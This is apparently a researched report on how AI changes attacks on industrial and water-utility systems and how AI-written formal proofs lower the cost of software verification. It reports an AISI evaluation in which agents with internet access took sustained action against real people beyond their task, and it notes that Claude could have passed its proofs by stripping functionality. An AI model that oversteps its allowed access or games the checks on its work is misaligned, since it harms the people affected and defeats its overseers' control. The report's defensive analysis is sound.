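Suppose an intruder facing the four barriers in the earlier example doesn't have to repeat any already passed, and defenders catch and permanently expel the intruder after half of all failed tries. If each try has a 10% chance of success, the intruder gets through all four barriers about 0.1% of the time. That rises to about 20% if each try has a 50% chance, and to about 80% if each has a 90% chance, even though the alarms are equally good in all three cases. Monitoring that can also spot successful steps, such as an unusual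 command from a valid account, would hold up better.

### Attacks on industrial equipment

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 looked more closely at operational technology, and they reached different stages of an attack.

The security company Frenos tested only planning. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps towards particular goals. Sabin reports that three models produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best foreign open model reached 36%, and the best American one 5%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so it is hard to tell whether the weaker ones lacked skill or refused to help. Its researchers used a simple setup and thought a better one would have raised the scores.

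Booz Allen, a consulting company, let AI agents carry out attacks in an isolated laboratory with real equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. That is too fast for staff who have to drive to a remote pumping station, so only an automatic response or a device like the timer relay would protect the pumps.

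The hardest task was taking over a controller through a flaw in its software. The security company Forescout already had a working attack on one model of industrial controller and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Claude succeeded, but a researcher had to steer it away from dead ends and supply missing analysis. The final stage took about eight and a half hours of machine time, spread over several days, and cost $536. Most of that time and money went on one obstacle specific to the device. Once past it, Claude produced two working variations in 12 minutes. When the researchers then tried to turn the attack into lasting remote control, Claude permanently disabled the controller.

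Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, presented this as a threat to water utilities, among others. Forescout itself is more restrained and acknowledges that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. However, the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are weaker than the Mythos-class models that were already finding flaws at scale, so it probably understates what a well-equipped attacker could do by then. Disabling a controller is also a failure only for an attacker who wants to stay in control, and might satisfy one who wants to stop the pumps.

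Attackers often don't need to do such difficult work. Forescout notes that recent attacks on controllers connected to the internet disrupted American water and wastewater plants without sophisticated exploits. In August 2026 CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against exposed Siemens controllers in sectors such as water and energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). In these cases the plants had left out the first layer of defence, keeping the controller off the public internet. New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC NZ, calls that step one of the most effective, and tells organisations to assume an attacker will get in anyway.

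### Real intrusions

The Monterrey intrusion of January 2026 tested layered defences against an attacker who relied heavily on AI. According to Claw Times, Dragos examined more than 350 files and other traces from the campaign, most of them AI-written scripts. The largest was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. Claude wrote all of it and kept adding features and fixing parts that failed during the intrusion.

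Even so, a routine password on the gateway blocked the attempt on the plant. The case supports the advice in *Claude AI Guided Attackers to OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* to review the separation between office and plant networks. But it was a single attempt, made with much weaker models than those that solved Zero Energy.

AI agents have also reached outside systems without any human attacker. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July, AISI reported one of its own in August. It had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access, added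 monitoring during tests, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

A utility would recognise these measures as segmentation and monitoring, applied internally. AISI has more expertise than almost any water company, yet it found that it had allowed too much access and monitored too little. The agents did not have to defeat a barrier to get online, so the incident is a warning about permissions more than about hacking skill.

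The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (2026). Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Some lawyers doubt that the law covers these incidents, because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law would not cover tests in which developers let their most capable models practise attacks.

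### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from earlier literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI might change each. Later evidence allows a rough check of his analysis.

Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to strike, when, and with what goal. AI makes these advantages more valuable by reducing the effort each attempt takes. Targets are easy to find, as the exposed controllers show. Defenders need their systems to work reliably and face more bureaucracy, so a plant may wait months to install a patch, while a failed attempt does an attacker little harm. Defenders also have weaknesses that recur across organisations and that come from products many of them share. Once a model can exploit one installation of a shared product, attackers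 can use it against the others with little extra effort.

Defenders have long had the advantage of building the systems that attackers target. They can observe their own networks, place resources where they need them, and recover from damage. AI can help them do all of this better. In one AISI experiment, a model found, for less than £150, a five-step path by which an ordinary user of a cloud system could reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* argues that organisations can keep an advantage if they use AI to harden systems, investigate alerts and automate their response.

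The other five arguments for defenders look weaker than they did. Having to penetrate every layer is less of an obstacle now that capable models complete long chains of steps. Attacks were expected to take time, but Booz Allen's agents needed only minutes. Defenders outnumber attackers, but an attacker can run many copies of a model. Attackers also risk escalation and, being illegitimate, have to work in secret. Both still restrain governments and criminals, but may do little to restrain an AI acting for itself.

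Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field, and the evidence since then supports this. Microsoft can find and fix its own flaws faster, so AI may well leave its products safer. A small water utility receives those patches slowly, runs equipment that it can't easily replace, and faces attackers who get the new tools at once. For the next few years, AI will probably help those attackers more than it helps the utility, unless the utility limits what they can reach and damage. Utilities are also exposed to insider access and to operations against physical equipment. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, the advantage will move to areas like these, where people still add something, if both sides have similar tools for finding flaws.

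Lohn also considers AI that surpasses the best human experts, and argues that even it would face hard limits. An attacker can't copy data out faster than the connection allows, or guess a long random password without enough computing power. Lohn counts formally proven software among these limits, because no amount of intelligence would let an attacker break it directly. Defenders could then concentrate on protecting the assumptions behind the proof.

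## How does formal verification rule out an attack?

Engineers who verify a program prove that it meets its specification for every possible input, without trying to predict what an intruder will do.

### A copying routine

Programs that take in messages are a common target. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study from the US military's research agency, attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to bugs in parsers, the routines that turn outside input into data in memory. Suppose the tank's controller receives messages over the network. Each message states a length, n, and the controller copies that many bytes into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with 64 places numbered 0 to 63:

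```
if n > 64 then reject the message and stop
i := 0
while i < n
    buffer[i] := message[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The sender chooses n. If the controller accepted a longer message, the message would overwrite whatever lies after the buffer. If that includes the address of the next instruction to run, a carefully written message could take over the controller.

The engineers start with the specification: whatever n is, and whatever the message contains, every write must land in places 0 to 63.

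Next they give the program a mathematical meaning by describing the machine's state, here its memory and the values of i and n, and defining each instruction as a change from one state to another. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) did this for a large part of C, with memory as a function from addresses to bytes. They used fixed-size numbers, as a processor does, because a real counter that grows too large can wrap round to a small value. The counter in the copying routine never passes 64, so it can't wrap.

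The engineers then state what must hold before and after each step. For the last line they can write

{i < n} i := i + 1 {i ≤ n},

which means that if i is less than n beforehand, it is at most n afterwards. The first condition is the precondition and the second the postcondition. For the whole loop, the precondition is 0 ≤ n ≤ 64. The length check guarantees it, because the program only gets past the first line if n is at most 64, and the controller stores lengths as numbers that can't be negative.

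A loop may run many times, so the engineers look for a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass. Here it is

0 ≤ i ≤ n and n ≤ 64.

They now have three obligations to prove.

1. The invariant holds at the start. At that point i = 0 and 0 ≤ n ≤ 64, so 0 ≤ i ≤ n and n ≤ 64.
2. Every write lands inside the buffer. The program only enters the loop if i < n. Since n ≤ 64, it follows that 0 ≤ i < 64, so i is one of the places 0 to 63.
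3. Each pass preserves the invariant. Since i and n are whole numbers and i < n, i + 1 ≤ n. The write landed inside the buffer, so it can't have changed n, which the controller stores elsewhere.

The invariant holds when the loop starts (the first obligation) and each pass preserves it (the third), so the second obligation applies to every write the loop makes. The loop must end, because n − i falls by one on each pass and the loop stops when n − i reaches zero.

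Now delete the length check. The first obligation becomes: given n ≥ 0 and i = 0, prove that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and n ≤ 64. This is false when n = 65. An engineer could drop "n ≤ 64" from the invariant, and the first obligation would go through, but the second would then be

given 0 ≤ i < n, prove that i < 64.

The proof fails when n = 65 and i = 64, which is the 65th write, one place past the end of the buffer. These values also describe the attack. The CrowdStrike crash came from the same kind of error, in which the program read the 21st item in a list of 20.

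The last step is to run the proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic (*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, 2026). For example, it accepts the step from "i < n and n ≤ 64" to "i < 64". Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one may not be. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, so for difficult programs a person, or more recently an AI, has to supply the ideas.

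Even with its length check, the routine has a flaw that this proof doesn't cover, because the specification only restricts writes. An attacker could claim that n is 60 but send only ten bytes. The controller would then copy 50 bytes of whatever lies after the message in its memory, and might later send them back. Adding a rule that every read must stay within the bytes received would expose the flaw. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, also came from a missing bounds check and let attackers extract secret keys.

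### Proof and testing

Testers run a program on a sample of inputs. Fuzzing tools automate this by generating huge numbers of inputs, often at random, and recording which ones crash the program. Either method would soon find the missing length check, because any long message can trigger it. Rarer faults are harder to find. Suppose a routine mishandles one particular value of a four-byte field. The field has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a million random inputs have only about a 0.02% chance of including the bad one, while an attacker who has read the code may need only one attempt. Modern fuzzers improve the odds by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches, but they can't try every input, because even a 64-byte message has 2^512 possible contents, a number with 155 digits.

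Testing is still useful for verified software because it runs the real program on a real processor and can reveal that an assumption was wrong. The seL4 project runs hundreds of tests on every change to its code, including tests of hardware behaviour that the proof assumes. Fisher and colleagues also recommend testing before verification because it removes obvious bugs with little effort.

### Who does the work

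Formal verification tools differ in how much they can prove and how much work they require from a person. Automatic analysers, such as Facebook's Infer, require little. Infer takes under ten minutes to check a change to a program with millions of lines, but to run this fast it looks for only a few kinds of error, such as the use of a pointer that points to nothing.

A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) describes how this works with FDR, a checker from Oxford University. Engineers model the system's environment, write the specification, and build a model of the program or extract one from its code. Once the models exist, the engineers have little left to do. FDR follows every possible sequence of events and looks for one that the specification forbids. It tries shorter sequences first, so the first violation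 it finds is also the shortest.

The number of states is the main obstacle. Suppose a model of the tank has 300 water levels, 300 sensor readings and three valve positions, which gives 270,000 states. Two such tanks together have 73 billion, and three have about 20 quadrillion. Draper reports that FDR could visit up to 7 billion states an hour on a 16-core computer. At that speed, two tanks would take about ten hours and three would take about 320 years. The largest check Draper describes covered 1.2 trillion states and took five hours on 64 such computers. Engineers can often avoid the problem by checking each tank separately, but only if the tanks don't affect each other in ways that matter to the specification.

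Automated solvers can prove an obligation without visiting the states one by one. To prove the second obligation above, a solver can use algebra to show that no values satisfy 0 ≤ i < n, n ≤ 64 and i ≥ 64. Without "n ≤ 64", it would return a counterexample such as n = 65 and i = 64. Solvers have improved quickly. Fisher and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, while the best of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine.

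People often have to supply the loop invariants, however. For example, a program might find the whole-number square root r of a number N by counting upwards in a loop. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can't prove this program correct until somebody adds the invariant r² ≤ N. When researchers removed all such hints from 326 programs, the solver still verified about three quarters of them. These were mostly small programs, and larger ones tend to need more help.

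In interactive proof, a person plans the argument and states the intermediate facts, while a program called a proof assistant fills in routine steps and checks the result. This method can handle unlimited numbers of states and very detailed specifications, but it requires the most work. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues wrote that it required PhD-level expertise and was practical only for programs of up to around 100,000 lines.

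### What the proof is about

The protection a proof gives depends on the kind of property that the engineers have proved.

A memory-safety proof shows that a program never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. It rules out buffer overflows like the one in the example, and attacks that exploit memory the program has already released. It doesn't show that the program works correctly in other ways, so a memory-safe gateway could still let in anyone who leaves the password blank.

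Functional correctness is stronger. It means the program does exactly what its specification describes, for every input. If the specification lets in only people with a valid password, the proof excludes the blank-password attack, along with any hidden back door in the code it covers. It usually excludes memory errors as well. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows, memory leaks and arithmetic overflows among the errors that can't occur in the kernel's verified code if the proof's assumptions hold. But the program will reproduce any mistake in the specification. Klein and colleagues concede this, but say their specification is a third the size of the code and easier to reason about.

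Security properties limit what an attacker can do, even one who already controls part of the system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes several that researchers have proved for seL4. Integrity means a component can't change data unless the system's access policy allows it. Confidentiality means it can't obtain another component's data without permission, and authority confinement means it can never gain more access than the policy gives it. Together, these properties isolate the components from each other.

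Engineers could use this isolation in the gateway at the water works by putting the web page that managers use in one compartment and the program that sends commands to the plant in another. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the web page would then control only the first compartment. The attacker could still send any message that the policy lets the web page send, so the policy shouldn't let the web page open the valve.

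Proving confidentiality requires comparing two runs of the program, whereas the buffer example concerned one run at a time. The engineers have to show that an outsider would observe the same thing in both runs when only the secret differs. The proof covers only the observations included in their model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the model omits some channels, so the proof doesn't rule out every leak.

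### The kernel and the compiler

Researchers had verified a few realistic systems before AI could write proofs. The best known is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every other program on the computer. A microkernel is a kernel that leaves as much as possible outside itself. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 lines of the C but not the assembly or the code that starts the kernel.

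Klein and colleagues used three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract states what each operation does, the second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself. They proved that the second description allows everything the C code can do, and that the first allows everything the second allows. They modelled the programs that run on the kernel as able to do anything, so the proof covers malicious programs too.

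The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools and methods. Most of the effort in the first stage went into invariants, of which the kernel has more than 150. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the researchers began to verify it in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

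The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, people have found defects in the kernel's startup code, in versions the proof doesn't cover, and in assumptions about the hardware and compiler. This contrast is better evidence that the proof prevents defects than the clean record alone, because the same group wrote both kinds of code, tested both and put both into use.

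A processor runs machine instructions, so an error in compiling the C code could bring back an attack that the proof had ruled out. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. The compiler and its proof together total about 42,000 lines and took about three person-years to write.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results, and investigated any compiler whose program gave a different answer from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that compilers might share mistakes, and a majority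 vote would miss a mistake that most of them shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

CompCert had bugs too, all outside the parts its developers had verified. Six mistranslations came from its unverified front end, which reads the C code. Two more bugs arose because the model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in the middle part, which improves the program's speed, after about six years of processor time. They found such bugs in all the other compilers. CompCert's developer later extended the proof to more of the front end. The seL4 researchers extended theirs down to the machine code, so they no longer had to trust a compiler.

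### The HACMS aircraft

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested whether verified components could protect a whole vehicle. It hired a red team of professional hackers to look for weaknesses. The team had the source code and design documents but no physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The red team easily defeated the original vehicles. It took over a hobbyist's quadcopter in flight, and in 2013 it gained enough control of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, to crash it or send it anywhere.

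DARPA's researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of the software in Ivory, a restricted language that produces memory-safe C code, rather than proving each line by hand. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The red team attacked the new version for six weeks and failed to break in.

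The next test began with the attacker already inside the system. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments, one for critical code and the other for an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera. Boeing's engineers did much the same on the helicopter. The red team received full administrator rights in the Linux compartment. During one quadcopter flight the team destroyed the camera application, but in six weeks it never got out of the compartment or disturbed the flight controls. In February 2017 the helicopter was attacked in flight, with two test pilots aboard, through malicious camera software and an infected USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect flight safety.

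The second test is stronger evidence for verification than the first. The original quadcopter had no security, so a simple check on who sent each command would have stopped the first takeover. In the second test, the attackers started inside the system, which tested the isolation that the proof was supposed to guarantee. But nobody attacked a version with the same design but no proofs, so the results can't show how much the proofs added. Draper, which led the red team, praised an "unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, but reported that vulnerabilities remained, including some in the specifications.

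### Why proof stayed small

seL4's proof took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of code, according to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need only six person-years of proof, because they had already built the tools. Even then, a million lines would need about 700 person-years.

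Even this may be too low, since the work can grow faster than the program. An invariant about one data structure must still hold after every operation in the kernel, even those that seem unrelated to it. Each new feature can therefore require new proofs about old code. When the researchers added a batch version of some existing operations, they updated the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

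Fisher and colleagues compare the seL4 kernel with the CompCert compiler, which took much less work to verify. Unlike a kernel, a compiler has a short specification (its output must mean the same as its input) and stages separate enough to verify one at a time. They also advise against verifying existing code, because engineers have to reconstruct what it was meant to do and it wasn't designed with a proof in mind. MITRE's *Formal Methods Verification of Critical Functionality Implementation*, guidance for makers of embedded devices, also states that code designed for verification is much easier to verify. A utility with old controllers would therefore have had to replace their software before it could benefit much from proof.

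There were also few people to do the work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide, and many of them could not have verified a kernel.

Klein and colleagues argued that the cost was reasonable for software that needs the highest assurance. By an industry rule of thumb, certifying seL4 to a high level under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, would have cost $87 million, and the certification would have provided much weaker evidence. But most software doesn't need that certification. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would have removed them, and that users bore much of the cost of the bugs. Fisher and colleagues suggest that making companies liable for damage from bugs would strengthen the case for proof. Kleppmann expects the comparison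 between the costs of bugs and proofs to change because AI can now write much of the proof.

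## How far has AI lowered the cost of proof?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Language models were already writing parts of proofs, but a specialist had to guide them, and Kleppmann thought full automation might take a few years. Progress has been faster for some kinds of software. By November 2026 AI systems had written machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of more than a hundred open-source libraries, and about the encryption software behind the messaging service Signal. People still had to decide what the proofs should show, and the cost of that work has fallen much more slowly.

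### Why proof suits language models

Language models make mistakes, and in most kinds of work somebody has to find them. With proofs, the checker finds them automatically. If a proof contains a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, which wastes some computing power.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, an AI agent that relies on little more than feedback from a proof checker. Aria writes a complete proof and submits it to Coq, a proof assistant also known as Rocq. If Coq rejects the proof, it returns the failed step and the unproved goal, and Aria revises its attempt, up to thirty times. Without help from a Coq expert, Aria proved all 217 lemmas (intermediate results) in a set of safety proofs for the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. Many of the lemmas concern data that several parts of a program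 use at once, which is notoriously hard to reason about. However, researchers had published proofs of these lemmas years earlier, so the model may have learned from them.

Letting a model retry a proof is safe only because the checker is so strict. If each attempt at a true statement has a 10% chance of success, thirty attempts give about a 96% chance of a proof. But if a model makes a thousand attempts to prove a false statement, and a human reviewer wrongly accepts one bad proof in a hundred, the reviewer will almost certainly accept at least one. A sound checker would reject all thousand, so developers can let a model try as many times as their budget allows.

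Checking a proof can also take little enough time and memory to be done inside a running system. The Linux kernel has to decide whether small programs that users load into it are safe. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker that lets some of these programs come with a proof of their own safety, so the kernel only has to check that proof. Its developers proved that the time and memory Keel needs grow at most in proportion to the size of its input. They used Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop these proofs, but relied on Lean, another proof assistant, to check them.

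### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The project covers 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that uses random bytes to call the library. A harness for a compression library might compress the bytes, decompress them, and crash on purpose if the result differs from the original.

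*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications. The researchers compile the library and the harness into one program, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. Their software combines this program with formal descriptions of a RISC-V processor and Linux, and automatically generates the entire theorem, which states that the program ends normally for every input under 64 MB. Claude then writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.

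Such a theorem can cover more than crashes. If the compression harness never fails, then compressing and decompressing always returns the original data.

Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points, the places where a harness feeds data into a library. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof took 23 lines per line of C, and one line of C often becomes several instructions. Claude's proofs are therefore much longer than the experts' for the same amount of code, even though most of them establish a weaker property. Lim and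 colleagues note that the proofs need essentially no manual review, which makes their length less of a problem. People still have to check the theorem and the environment model.

The proof attempts also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML documents. Others appear only when the input reaches tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because each run takes so long. Large inputs are no harder for a proof attempt because it treats the length as an unknown number, as in the copying routine.

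When Claude found a bug, it patched the library, and the software generated a new theorem about the patched version. Claude could have cheated by removing functionality, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change. Until the maintainers accept the patches, the libraries people are using remain less safe than the patched versions. Accepting patches can take a lot of a maintainer's time, as happened with radare2.

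The theorems describe a simplified computer. Each program runs a single thread, so it does one thing at a time, and it has a fixed memory budget and all its code in one file. The gateway at the water works probably handles several connections at once, loads shared libraries as it runs, and doesn't have a RISC-V processor, so the theorem wouldn't directly apply to it. The proof still gives some evidence about the same library compiled for another processor, because many bugs are in the source code, but it no longer guarantees anything. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove.

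Two smaller results went beyond fuzz tests. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 that differed all involved known edge cases. Since the proof had already shown that the interpreter follows the formal description, this experiment mainly tested whether the description was right.

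### Signal, and a wider range of machines

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on a harder kind of property in libsignal, the code that encrypts Signal's messages. An AI agent, guided by people, wrote specifications in Lean. Other agents then worked together without human help to prove that the compiled code met them. The project took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

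The proofs cover what happens when two people start a conversation and exchange messages. They show, for example, that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again after a theft. Earlier researchers had proved such properties for the designs of encryption protocols, but programmers can make mistakes when they implement a sound design. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect these guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol. Engineers who log in to a waterworks from home depend on similar protocols, and a proof of this kind would cover some of the code that an attacker can reach before entering a password.

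EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the scope more carefully. DeepMind verified a small command-line program linked to libsignal, and the proofs don't cover key generation. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the attacker. For an attacker with an ordinary computer, the proofs rely on explicit assumptions about how hard the basic encryption methods are to break. For a future attacker with a quantum computer, DeepMind used a more idealised model of encryption and proved only that the initial exchange stays secret.

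DeepMind also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each one violated a security theorem. The specifications were therefore strong enough to exclude those two real mistakes. This is a useful test because a specification that is too weak will accept buggy code, but two bugs are a small sample.

Other groups have extended this work to more kinds of computer. At the end of October, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors but harder to describe formally. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental encryption library written by language models, runs on six families of processor. Its proofs show that the machine code computes the right answer and that its running time doesn't depend on secrets,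 which blocks one of the side channels mentioned earlier. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points to Harmonic, an AI company that began with mathematical proofs and now verifies C programs and hardware designs. Hardware proofs could be especially valuable, since most software proofs assume that the processor works.

Interest in formal verification has certainly spread, and Keles concludes that AI has made it mainstream, much as Kleppmann predicted. But Keles's evidence is mainly new companies, a few large demonstrations and enthusiasm among people who build AI coding tools. This is still a long way from verified software in ordinary products, let alone in pumping stations.

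### What a proof costs now

The saving in human labour varies widely. Before language models could help, a highly optimised encryption program of a few thousand lines usually took months to verify, according to *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022). A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a language for blockchain programs. The project produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, about four or five times as long. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply the new ideas.

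Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a far larger saving. AI models translated 1,276 definitions and theorems in a textbook from Rocq into Lean and proved that each translation was faithful. The models did 97% of the work alone. People spent about two days on six very difficult statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would otherwise have needed 2.75 years, roughly 300 times as long.

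The estimate comes from a company that develops these tools, and its baseline is work that nobody actually did. But a large difference between the two projects is plausible, because software could generate the specification in Theorem's project, where a correct translation is one that means the same as the original. Sergey had to work out much more of the argument.

When models work alone, the cost is mostly computing. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. If a line of proof takes 15 tokens, a finished proof of 600,000 lines takes about nine million. The model's reasoning and failed attempts also use tokens, and can easily use more than the proof itself. Better models reduce this part of the cost by failing less often, even if the price per token stays the same.

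The dollar figures for Anthropic and Theorem's work come from a Chinese-language repost, so they are best treated as rough. The repost puts the cost of verifying OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed, at about $220,000. OpenSSL has several hundred thousand lines of C. At seL4's rate, verifying 500,000 lines would take over 1,100 person-years, or about $230 million if a person-year costs $200,000. The new figure is about a thousand times lower, but if it covers only a proof that the code doesn't crash, the guarantee is much weaker than seL4's.

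The repost also includes Theorem's projection that verifying 95% of the machine code in the Nix ecosystem, a very large collection of software packages, would cost $134 million by the end of 2027. At today's price, that budget would pay to verify only about 600 libraries like OpenSSL, so the projection probably depends on prices continuing to fall. The repost reports a doubling about every two months, which would mean seven doublings between October 2026 and the end of 2027. If the amount of code a dollar can verify is what doubles, the price would fall by a factor of 128.

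Small changes in the trend make a large difference to the estimated cost. The table shows what the same work would cost at the end of 2027 if progress were slower, assuming the $134 million estimate relies on all seven doublings.

| Code verified per dollar doubles every | Price falls by a factor of | Cost of the same work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 128 | $134 million |
| 4 months | 11 | $1.5 billion |
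| 6 months | 5 | $3.4 billion |
| Never | 1 | $17 billion |

A trend this steep is hard to extrapolate for more than a year. The first gains may have come from fixing obvious inefficiencies, and the remaining programs may be harder. But AI systems have recently become much better at long proofs. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. This makes it less likely that large programs are too long for AI to handle.

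The projection also depends on progress that more computing power won't automatically provide. Large parts of an ordinary Linux system run several threads or load shared libraries, so somebody has to extend the model of the machine to cover them. Many packages have no fuzz harness, so a person or an AI has to write a specification. Verifying 95% of the machine code also wouldn't necessarily cover 95% of the risk, because the last 5% might include the programs that are hardest to verify because they do the most complicated things with untrusted data.

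Reusing proofs could greatly reduce the work of verification. Suppose a hundred programs of equal size share a library that makes up half of each program's code. Verifying the library once for all of them, instead of a hundred times, would cut the total work by almost half. Lim and colleagues list reuse across shared dependencies as future work. It also requires a different kind of theorem, because a proof that a library is safe when one test calls it gives little assurance that it is safe when another program does.

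Even at the slower rates, verification would cost a few billion dollars, which a government or a group of large technology companies could afford. If verification at this scale fails, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of things that take a long time to obtain even with enough money.

### Knowing what to prove

Lim and colleagues argue that AI has shifted the bottleneck from how to prove something to what to prove. They illustrate the difficulty with a constructed example, a library that lets programs read a stream of data in pieces. Before each read, the library should check that the program requests no more bytes than remain, but it compares the request with the total size of the stream instead.

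The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the whole stream remains, so the faulty check gives the right answer and Claude could prove that the harness never crashes. But if an ordinary program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the library allows the second request because 40 is less than 64, and the program reads 16 bytes past the end. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the library is safe. Since the example is artificial, it can't show how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug.

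Lim and colleagues propose a more general harness, which treats its input as instructions to call the library in any order the library's rules permit. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly, so it could be reused. AI agents worked out the rules from each library's code and documentation, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as proof challenges for others. These proofs will be harder because they must cover call sequences of any length.

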